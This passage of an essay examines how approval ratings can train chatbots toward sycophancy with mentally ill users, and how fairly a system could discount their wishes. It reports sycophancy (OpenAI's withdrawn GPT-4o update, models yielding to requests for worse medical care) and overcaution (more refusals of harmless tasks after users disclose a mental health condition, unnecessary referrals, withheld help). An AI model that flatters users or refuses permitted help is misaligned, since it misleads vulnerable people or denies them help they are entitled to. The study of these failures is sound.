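Milder cases were much more common. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software development. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Potential disempowerment was more common when users were more vulnerable. One group of users consulted Claude on almost every decision, including whether to shower or eat first.

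A Claude model assigned these ratings on a four-point scale from none to severe. In a test against human judgements, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This standard is lenient because it counts a "mild" rating and a "moderate" rating as agreement.

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three kinds of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. Approval was below average when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or followed advice against their own values, and these transcripts often contained regret, for example about a message Claude had drafted for a partner. But approval stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief.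 An AI can therefore learn of a mistake from ratings once the user notices it, but users who still believe a false story have no reason to mark down the chatbot that confirmed it.

The researchers interpret the higher ratings cautiously. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less agreeable reply. People who leave ratings may not be typical users. The study measured the potential for harm, so it could not confirm that most of these users were harmed. Some people may simply like handing over decisions. The comparison included everyone who left a rating, so it does not show how distressed users in particular rate such replies.

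Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that scores replies during training, which had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to get Claude to take over a user's judgement, then selected those the preference model scored highest. This did not substantially change the share of disempowering replies. Training on broader criteria than raw user ratings may therefore avoid rewarding such replies, but may not discourage them either.

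### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has described a case in which user approval helped make a model worse. On 24 April 2025 the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, and four days later began withdrawing it. The updated model was sycophantic, or too eager to please. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

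The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Raising w has a similar effect in the example above. OpenAI's early assessment does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

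Approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI's standard tests looked good, though none specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It had used approval both to train the model and to check the result, so the check was likely to miss any fault that users enjoyed. OpenAI has since said that concerns about behaviour can block a release even when user trials go well.

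### Why developers can't just ignore ratings from distressed users

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated how many users show signs of serious distress. In a given week, about 0.07 per cent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, these rates come to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates could change a good deal as its methods improve. The estimates also leave out most depression and anxiety, so they would probably not include the choir singer.

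A developer who tries to solve the problem by discarding ratings from people who seem ill could mostly discard ratings from people who are not. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of users with signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, 700 would have such signs. The detector would flag 630 of them and 9,993 other users, so only about 6 per cent of the people whose ratings were discarded would have such signs.

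Even if an AI could perfectly detect which users are distressed, that would not justify discarding all of their ratings. People in a manic episode can tell when a chatbot has misread a question or talked down to them, and a thumbs-down may be their only way to complain.

### Tahseen's proposal for judging reliability

Tahseen, in *When AI Colludes*, published in May 2026, proposes that developers assess whether preference data are clinically reliable. Tahseen, a psychiatrist, borrows the term "collusion", which clinicians use when one of them accepts a patient's unreliable account without checking it, whether or not the patient is being honest. An AI system can do something similar under three conditions:

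- it receives input from a source whose reliability nobody has assessed;
- its training rewards agreement with that input;
- nothing checks the input against other evidence.

Tahseen argues that current preference training routinely meets all three conditions. In the case of the man asking about rabies, nobody has assessed what his thumbs-up means, training rewards the reply that earned it, and nobody checks whether he asked again an hour later.

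Tahseen acknowledges that the comparison with a clinician is limited. A chatbot has no intentions and no professional duty to a particular patient. Millions of unidentified users take the place of the patient, and the people who select and label the data take the place of the clinician. Checking is also harder, because an annotator may see only a short exchange.

Under the proposal, clinicians would help write rules for annotators on when to prefer a reply that questions an apparently distorted account, such as one given during psychosis or mania. Researchers would then measure how well annotators agreed and whether models trained on their choices behaved better. Tahseen describes the proposal as conceptual and leaves open whether involving clinicians would make models safer.

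More than 170 clinicians helped with OpenAI's October 2025 update, for instance by writing ideal replies or rating the model's. Those who rated replies agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They judged that the new model gave 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. These ratings show that the model came closer to clinicians' standards, but they don't measure whether users got better.

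The proposal is strongest where a distorted account concerns facts, as when an annotator reasonably prefers a reply that doubts the neighbours are spies. But when the singer says she no longer cares about the choir, favouring replies that challenge her would mean assuming that depression explains her loss of interest, which is the question the system is supposed to answer. Tahseen calls for transparent criteria, outside audits and the involvement of people with lived experience of mental illness, which would at least make such assumptions easier to challenge.

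### When caution does harm

A developer might make a chatbot more cautious to reduce sycophancy, but caution can also feed anxiety. In August 2025, Guo and colleagues gave three chatbots 21 health worries based on the experiences of two team members who had OCD or had recovered from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended an unnecessary medical visit in 52 per cent of its replies, GPT-5 in 19 per cent and Qwen in none. Gemini acknowledged the low risk in 62 per cent of its replies, while GPT-5 and Qwen did so in nearly all of theirs.

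In one case, the user described chest pain that doctors had examined more than 20 times and found harmless. The doctors had advised against seeking more reassurance, but Gemini suggested seeing a healthcare provider if the user was worried. GPT-5 said an emergency was unlikely and advised against going to the emergency room. It suggested ways to manage anxiety and recommended long-term care, but said new or severe symptoms would be different.

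The test was small, and one of the two team members who came up with the questions also labelled the replies. A second person relabelled ten of them and agreed only moderately with the original labels. Nobody measured how the replies affected anxious people. But Guo and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt relieved. If chatbots have the same effect, telling the man with OCD to watch for symptoms could keep him checking, as constant reassurance does. A plain statement that the risk is negligible, with no list of symptoms, would suit most people who ask, and the chatbot would not need to know who has a diagnosis.

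Caution can also mean withholding help because someone is upset. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) gave three models scripts in which a 30-year-old describes a terrible day and feeling past their prime, then asks which luxury item would make them look impressive, where to meet someone famous, or how to lose weight, perhaps with appetite suppressants and surgery. All three models usually said that getting what the person asked for would not fix the underlying distress. Claude 4.6 never helped with the request itself, while GPT 5.4 helped in an average of 91 out of 100 sessions and Grok 4.1 in 99.

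The 900 sessions amount to only about nine test cases, because each model received the same three scripts 100 times at a setting that keeps its replies nearly constant. Lee scores a reply that recommends a bag as a failure to protect the user, even if it also says that a bag won't bring respect. That is debatable, since an upset adult can usually decide whether to buy a bag. Lee also criticises Claude's policy for treating the person's goal as entirely illegitimate.

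Lee warns that overly restrictive replies lead people to disengage or find a way around them. The experiment had no human participants, so it could not test this. The warning is plausible, though, because some of the women Tan and colleagues interviewed resented being dismissed. Ratings would capture only part of the problem, because people who give up on a chatbot stop rating it.

### When users press for what they want

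Distress seems to matter less than insistence. In *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 450 medical and veterinary cases. A language model played a parent, an adult child or a pet owner asking for advice, in conversations of up to five turns. In some, the caregiver asked for care that clinical sources showed to be worse for the patient.

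Among cases where a model first gave appropriate advice, requests for worse care raised the share in which its advice later became inappropriate by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, compared with neutral follow-up questions. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1 per cent of these cases in its first reply to such a request, 42.0 per cent after one follow-up and 70.2 per cent by the fifth turn. The researchers also varied how caregivers spoke, including a style that expressed fear, guilt or distress. Without a request for worse care, these speaking styles added an average of only 2.0 to 6.9 points.

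The models changed their advice about as often when the patient asked for the worse care as when a caregiver did. A competent patient may choose worse care for their own reasons, but a caregiver's wishes have less authority over someone else's treatment. A model can accept even a patient's choice without changing its medical advice. The callers were simulated, and another model judged most of the replies. However, two medical trainees who reviewed 60 conversations also found that the models changed their advice more often when callers asked for worse care. The study does not show that approval training caused these changes.

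Models can remain reliable in some conversations that developers specifically test. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that its latest models were over 95 per cent reliable in long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. Those tests used a different standard, so the two results are not directly comparable.

### Ratings later, stated goals and outcomes

A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong. Approval can show that a reply was clear, welcome or immediately useful, but not that it served what the person values, particularly when an illness affects what brings them relief or what they believe.

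One remedy is to ask users again later. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the withdrawn update, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Its fuller account a few days later reports no test of that change. The Claude ratings suggest that delayed feedback would identify messages people regret sending but would often miss false beliefs they still hold. Delayed feedback would also have the same weakness as gratitude after treatment, because a chatbot may have persuaded the person who later approves of it.

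A system could also compare its replies with goals the person has stated. Sharma and colleagues suggest periodic check-ins and assistants that remember a user's values, but have tested neither. The man with OCD could say, on a calm day, that he wants one answer to each health worry and a reminder of his therapy exercises after that. Comparing replies with the standard he set would provide some of the checking that Tahseen finds missing.

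The most direct test would be whether people's lives improve. *Alignment Plausibility* (Williams, Zannone and Mateen, 2026) recommends that developers reward replies that challenge people when good clinical practice calls for it, and check for growing dependency over weeks and months. It reports that monitoring of psychological outcomes after release is still rare, except for acute crises. But some trials have measured outcomes. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised studies from 2025 of sustained AI use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being.

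Outcomes need interpretation too. If the man's questions about rabies fell from 19 a week to two, he might be recovering, or he might have found another chatbot that reassures him every time.

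## Fairness: who bears the errors

A developer who can't tell whether a user has recovered or merely changed chatbots will misjudge some people whatever the system assumes, but the assumption affects which people. If the system treats everyone as a typical learner, it will take the choir singer's absences at face value, and it will most often misread people with disorders. If it gives less weight to the wishes of people who seem ill, the singer will have to convince her assistant that she means what she says, while the other altos won't. Both policies are unfair, though in different senses.

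### What fairness could require

Equal treatment means that the same request gets the same response whoever makes it. A system that assumes everyone learns from reward in the typical way meets this standard because it applies one rule to everybody, even though the rule works less well for people who learn differently.

Equal error rates are a different standard. Dang, Cascarano and colleagues (2024) use two versions of it in *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction*. "Equal opportunity" requires a system to detect the same share of depressed people in every group, such as men and women. "Equalized odds" also requires the same rate of false alarms. They prefer equal opportunity because they want to build tools for primary care, where a doctor can correct a false alarm but a missed case may go untreated. That reasoning fails for an assistant that discounts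 the wishes of people it judges to be ill. No doctor reviews the assistant's judgment and the user may never learn of it, so false alarms matter at least as much as missed cases.

Equal standing means that what someone says about their own wishes should start with the same weight as anyone else's. A listener should lower that weight only for a reason specific to that statement. If the singer writes that rehearsals have moved to Mondays and the choir's calendar lists Thursdays, her assistant can doubt her on that point, as it would doubt anyone. But it should not doubt her account of what she wants merely because she is depressed.

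These standards can conflict. A screening program could be equally accurate for men and women and still deny equal standing to everyone it flags. To equalise error rates, a developer might also have to treat men and women unequally, for example by setting a lower threshold for men, so that the same answers would flag a man but not a woman.

### How many people a screen would misjudge

To discount only the wishes of people who are ill, a system needs some way to identify them, and learning rates won't provide one. Pike and Robinson found that punishment learning rates were 0.107 standard deviations higher in patients than in controls. With that difference, a random patient would have a higher rate than a random control only about 53 per cent of the time. For two bell curves of the same width, that figure is Φ(0.107 / √2), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a point.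 A screen that flagged everyone above the control average would catch 54 per cent of patients and 50 per cent of everyone else. If 5 per cent of users were patients, only 5.4 per cent of flagged users would be patients.

Now imagine a much better screen. It detects 80 per cent of affected people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90 per cent of the others (its specificity). With 100,000 users, 5 per cent of them affected, it would give these results:

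| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4,000 | 9,500 | 13,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 85,500 | 86,500 |
| Total | 5,000 | 95,000 | 100,000 |

About 70 per cent of the people it flags are not affected. Unaffected users outnumber affected ones by nineteen to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct detections. Specificity would have to be about 96 per cent for half of the flags to be right.

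Some requests from the 4,000 people correctly flagged will also reflect what they value. Suppose that each user makes one request, and that half of the affected people's requests come from their illness and half reflect their values. Discounting every flagged person's request would then be right for 2,000 people and wrong for 11,500. The system would do better to take everyone at their word, unless taking a symptom at face value does about six times as much harm as discounting a real wish.

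Even with equal error rates, a flag is more likely to be correct in a group where the illness is more common. Where 10 per cent of people are affected, about 47 per cent of the same screen's flags are correct, compared with 30 per cent where 5 per cent are affected. When an illness is more common in one group than another, no useful screen can have the same two error rates and the same share of correct flags in both groups, unless it raises no false alarms.

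It also matters whether the same people keep bearing the errors. Someone whose ordinary writing resembles a depressed person's will probably trigger the screen every week, and so will others who write like them. The burden would be shared if a different 9,500 users met with a little extra doubt each week.

### Who gets missed and who gets mistaken for ill

Dang and colleagues trained models to predict depression from people's circumstances, health and habits, using four datasets from the United States, France and Britain. In three of the four, the models detected depressed women more often than depressed men, by 11, 17 and 41 percentage points. In the fourth, a group of French students, depression was about equally common in both sexes and the gap was not significant. False-alarm rates followed a similar pattern. When an illness is more common in one group, a model tends to associate it with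 that group's characteristics. A value learner that relied on such a model would miss illness more often in men and wrongly doubt women more often.

Deleting sex from the data only partly solved the problem, which suggests that other answers carried some of the same information. Giving more weight to under-represented combinations of group and outcome usually narrowed the gaps without reducing accuracy. In the smallest dataset, though, every method of correcting for sex made the predictions noticeably less accurate, and correcting for one characteristic often made the model less fair on another.

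Developers can't assume that errors will always run in the same direction. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* reports a model that ranked patients by risk about equally well within each sex, but underestimated women's risk and overestimated men's. Errors may be impossible to measure properly for small groups. In *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, some models detected none of the Black patients who attempted suicide, but one test set contained only one such patient and another only twelve.

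Language also affects the results. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Qwen3 to rate the severity of depression in social media posts, each presented in English and in Chinese. Overall accuracy differed by at most three percentage points, but GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. The Chinese posts were translations, which may have lost something, and newer models may behave differently. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses* found the same tendency with a different method, and also found that models recommended a therapist more readily when asked in English. A bilingual singer might therefore seem more depressed to her assistant in one language than in the other.

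In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models in a multilingual depression corpus*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) used recordings in English, Spanish and Dutch of people describing something they were looking forward to. They balanced the samples by age and gender before training models to recognise more severe symptoms. Accuracy still varied noticeably between languages, and age affected it more consistently than gender did. The recordings averaged about 30 words, so a single phrase could make a large difference.

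Evidence about neurotype, such as autism, is less direct. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites work suggesting that voice analysis may label autistic people's speech "monotonous", and that hiring software may treat a lack of eye contact as a lack of confidence. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) found that a detector of AI-written text was more likely to flag posts by people who were probably autistic. That detector was not built to detect illness, but a system that looks for departures from typical writing could make the same kind of mistake. A flat tone may be unusual for one person and normal for another, so an assistant should compare a person's messages with their own earlier ones before comparing them with other people's.

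A screen may also miss people who are coping well. *When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (2026) suggests that language models sometimes overlook an illness because they weigh its symptoms against signs such as social support and the ability to keep functioning. The teacher who is considering resignation, for example, might still be marking every essay on time.

### Being believed less because of a diagnosis

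Even with a perfectly accurate screen, an AI would still have to decide how much the result should count against what a person says. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a listener believes someone less because of prejudice against a group they belong to. This is one kind of epistemic injustice, which wrongs people as knowers. Crichton, Carel and Kidd (2017), in *Epistemic injustice in psychiatry*, argue that people with mental disorders are more vulnerable to epistemic injustice than people with physical illnesses, because the stereotypes about them are so strong.

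They give the example of a young man on a psychiatric ward in Munich who said he was related to the Soviet leader of the time. The consultant took this as a delusion, and so as evidence of psychosis, but it was true. In another case, a hospital detained a former nun after police found smoke damage in her house. She explained that she had burned incense for years to drive away evil spirits. A tribunal ended the detention because it found that her beliefs fitted her faith and that nothing showed she was psychotic. Such anecdotes can't show how common the problem is, but they show how a label can lead people to read an ordinary statement as a symptom.

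Honesty can also count against a patient who has the label. Crichton and colleagues point out that experienced patients learn to keep quiet about psychotic symptoms because mentioning them may lead to detention. If a patient mentions them anyway, a psychiatrist may conclude that the patient could not hold back and that the illness is therefore especially severe.

Another cause they identify is doctors' preference for "hard" evidence, such as scans and blood tests, over what patients report. A value learner could easily acquire a similar preference. A fitted learning rate or a chart of attendance looks objective beside the sentence "I want to leave the choir", but neither is evidence about her values without assumptions that nobody has checked. Crichton and colleagues accept that people can be wrong about their own desires. But people also have a kind of access to many of their desires that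 nobody else has, so doctors should believe what patients say about them unless there is good reason not to.

Tahseen describes the clinician's task differently, as "not to disbelieve, but to test the account". A patient who faces detention may play down symptoms, and one who wants a controlled drug may exaggerate them. Testing a patient's account is compatible with equal standing if the reason for testing would apply to anybody, as an incentive to mislead would. The singer has no such incentive, because she gains nothing by pretending that she wants to leave.

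Better listening may not be enough to prevent testimonial injustice. *Psychiatrization, assertions of epistemic justice, and the question of agency* argues that diagnosis itself drives this injustice, and that blaming individual clinicians' manners hides the cause. Crichton and colleagues agree that a diagnosis brings stigma, but note that it also gives access to treatment. An assistant that stores the word "depressed" in the singer's profile exposes her to the stigma without providing treatment.

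### Stigma in language models

Language models learn from what people have written, including about mental illness. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) gave five models short descriptions of people with signs of depression, schizophrenia or alcohol dependence, or with only everyday troubles. They then asked questions from a US survey of public attitudes, such as whether the model would work closely with the person or expected them to be violent. GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38 per cent of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model 75 per cent. Every model always refused to have the person with alcohol dependence marry into the family. None gave stigmatising answers about the person with everyday troubles.

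The models gave these answers even though their instructions told them not to stigmatise clients. But the question about someone marrying into the family doesn't apply to a chatbot, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may not predict how a model behaves.

Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, extended the test to eight mostly newer models and four more conditions, and examined the reasoning the models wrote before answering. They found much more stigma in the reasoning than in the answers. The models often treated even everyday troubles as signs of illness, particularly when instructed to act as a therapist. One description was of a man who sometimes felt worried or slept badly but got on well with his family. The model's answer was "probably willing" to have him marry into the family, but its reasoning cited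 his emotional struggles as a reason for caution.

Claude Opus 4.5 did this least, with 18 stigma labels on its reasoning about everyday troubles, compared with 40 to 58 for the other models. However, Claude Opus 4.5 also assigned the labels, which may have biased the count in its favor. Sankar and colleagues also counted stereotypes that a model mentioned but then outweighed with other considerations, such as accepting someone with depression because the condition is treatable. They work for BetterHelp, which sells online therapy and so has a commercial interest in how well chatbots perform. If the finding about everyday troubles holds up, it matters more for a value learner than the survey answers, because a system that mistakes ordinary sadness for illness will raise many false alarms.

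Yildirim (2026) tested behaviour more directly in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*. Yildirim gave models 176 harmless tasks, some with a short biography that said the user had an office job and liked films. One version of the biography ended with "I have a mental health condition."

| Model | Refusals with no biography | With biography | With biography and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
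| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

The biography alone caused much of the increase. The disclosure added a modest effect that was not always statistically significant. These tasks were harmless versions of malicious ones, so models may refuse them more often than everyday requests. In a small follow-up, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect. The refusals might come from stigma or from caution meant to protect vulnerable users, but either way the person who disclosed a condition gets less help with the same task.

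People notice when a system treats them as a risk. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), users described refusals as invalidating when a chatbot misread what they meant. One had used ChatGPT for support and spiritual guidance, but it began to steer the conversation away from religious practices that mattered to their well-being. The former nun in Crichton and colleagues' example had much the same experience with her psychiatrist.

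### When dissent and difference counted as illness

Doctors have sometimes given mistakes of this kind medical authority. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright proposed "drapetomania", a supposed disease that made enslaved people run away. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", whose alleged signs included a preoccupation with reforming society. They confined the poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya with this diagnosis after she protested in Red Square against the 1968 invasion of Czechoslovakia.

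The American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder in 1973, after years of protest by gay activists. At its meeting the year before, the psychiatrist John Fryer had told colleagues that he was gay, but wore a mask and disguised his voice to protect his career. The association's manual kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their own homosexuality until 1987. A value learner that used the approval test of authenticity would have made a similar mistake. A gay man who had absorbed other people's contempt might sincerely wish to be rid of his desires, and the system would have inferred that they were not his.

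In all of these cases, doctors could treat a person's objection as further evidence of the illness. Before releasing a system, developers can check for this fault by asking what a user could say or do to make the system withdraw an inference. If the answer is nothing, the system should not act on that inference.

The neurodiversity movement, which grew out of autistic people's activism in the 1990s, argues more broadly that autism and some other conditions are natural variations in how minds work, and that much of the difficulty they cause comes from surroundings designed for other people. On this view, a "typical learner" is just the most common kind, and departing from it is not an error. *Fundamental issues in epistemic injustice in healthcare* describes a second injustice that Fricker identified, "hermeneutical injustice", in which prejudice keeps a society from developing the concepts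 needed to understand some people's experience. A value learner with a short list of possible biases could cause the same harm. If its only explanations for eating the same lunch every day are a strong liking and a compulsion, it cannot represent someone for whom a fixed lunch makes the rest of the day manageable.

Clinicians can reply that untreated illness silences people too. Severe depression can leave someone without the energy to ask for anything, and Tahseen suggests that depressed people may write less online and so be under-represented in the text that models learn from. Crichton and colleagues cite evidence that early treatment improves the outlook in schizophrenia. An assistant that refused on principle to consider illness would have nothing useful to offer the teacher when she writes that she has never been any good at her job.

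The neurodiversity argument is strongest for lifelong traits, because an autistic person has no earlier, non-autistic self whose values a system could claim to protect. The clinical reply is strongest for episodes that the person has recovered from before and describes as illness when well. Neither argument settles the case of long-standing anorexia, which falls between lifelong traits and such episodes.

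### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if a system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, even if the developer did not intend this. A betting app that detected mania and offered bonuses at four in the morning would probably break the rule. But EU law generally reserves the term "disability" for long-term impairments, so a first episode of depression may fall outside it. The ban also does not cover an assistant that wrongly discounts the singer's request, because the assistant is not exploiting a vulnerability.

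The Act also regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It prohibits this in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally treats such systems as high-risk, and whoever uses one must tell the people exposed to it. The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. None of these rules applies to an assistant that infers a mood only from the words of an email, because words alone are not biometric data.

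Data protection law fills much of that gap. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids organisations to process information about mental health unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the protection extends to sensitive facts that data reveal only indirectly, and in 2023 that it applies whether or not the information is correct. The 9,500 people whom the imaginary screen wrongly flagged would therefore probably have the same protection as the 4,000 it flagged correctly.

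The United States has no equivalent national rule. Its health privacy law, HIPAA, mainly binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so it usually doesn't apply to a general-purpose assistant. But Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 also covers health information that a company infers from other data.

Privacy law makes it harder to find out whether a system makes more mistakes about people with bipolar disorder, because the developer has to know which users have it. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias, but many personal assistants would not count as high-risk. Their developers would mostly have to rely on volunteers, who may differ from people who prefer to keep a diagnosis private.

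### Remedies and their costs

Developers could rely on users to disclose a condition. The system would then not have to guess, and users could say how it should use the information. But Yildirim's results suggest that disclosure can reduce the help people get, and people who have learned to hide symptoms from doctors may also hide them from an assistant. A user in a first manic episode may not think there is anything to disclose. Disclosure works best when it gives people extra options, such as a reminder they have asked for, without removing any.

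Another remedy is to show people what the system has inferred and let them correct it. The GDPR already gives people rights to see their personal data and to have mistakes corrected, although it is less clear how these rights apply to a probability. With the screen in the example, 13,500 people would learn that they might be ill, and most of them would not be. Some would find that upsetting, and a few might start to believe they were ill. Some people who were ill would delete a correct inference. That seems acceptable for an assistant that handles choir memberships, because it can ask about the membership without determining whether anyone is depressed.

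A system can avoid most of these difficulties if the stakes of a request, rather than a diagnosis, trigger its safeguards. Suppose that in one year 1 per cent of unaffected users and 4 per cent of affected users ask their assistant to spend most of their savings at once. The screen is as accurate for them as for everyone else.

| Who has to wait a day | Affected users delayed | Unaffected users delayed | Users labelled as probably ill |
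|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who makes such a request | 200 | 950 | 0 |
| Only those the screen has flagged | 160 | 95 | 13,500 |

The rule based on stakes makes ten times as many unaffected people wait, which is a real harm to someone who is about to lose a house purchase. But it also covers the 40 affected people whom the screen missed, treats everyone alike and labels nobody. It seems the fairer option when the wait is short and users can switch it off in advance. It might not be for a long wait or a refusal, though graded responses make those rarer. The threshold should depend on a person's means, because a fixed limit of £500 would rarely affect the rich and could hold up a poorer user's rent.

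Affected people can also help decide what counts as a good response, but including them in proportion to their numbers may change little. Suppose that 70 per cent of unaffected annotators prefer reply A, while 80 per cent of affected annotators prefer reply B. If 5 per cent of annotators are affected, 67.5 per cent of votes still go to A. To serve the minority, a developer has to analyse their votes separately or let individuals set their own preferences.

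In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 335 people with lived experience of mental health problems. Of these, 62.7 per cent said empathy mattered most in a therapist's response. The researchers turned the answers into profiles, using 100 profiles to train models and 50 to test them. A language model then judged pairs of replies as the person in each profile might.

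Training on empathy alone produced a model that won 93.6 per cent of its comparisons on empathy but only 47.8 per cent on safety. Training on both gave 77.6 and 62.6 per cent. Following only the most popular first choice would therefore have sacrificed other qualities that the same people valued. They gave every quality they rated an average score between 4.16 and 4.35 out of 5.

In a blind comparison, clinicians preferred a model trained on several of the surveyed qualities to the original, but they agreed with one another on overall preference only slightly more often than chance would predict. The people surveyed influenced the training through their rankings, which a language model interpreted for each reply. Someone who ranked autonomy first might have objected to a particular answer for reasons that no profile recorded, so developers should also show people like the singer the replies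 and ask what they think.
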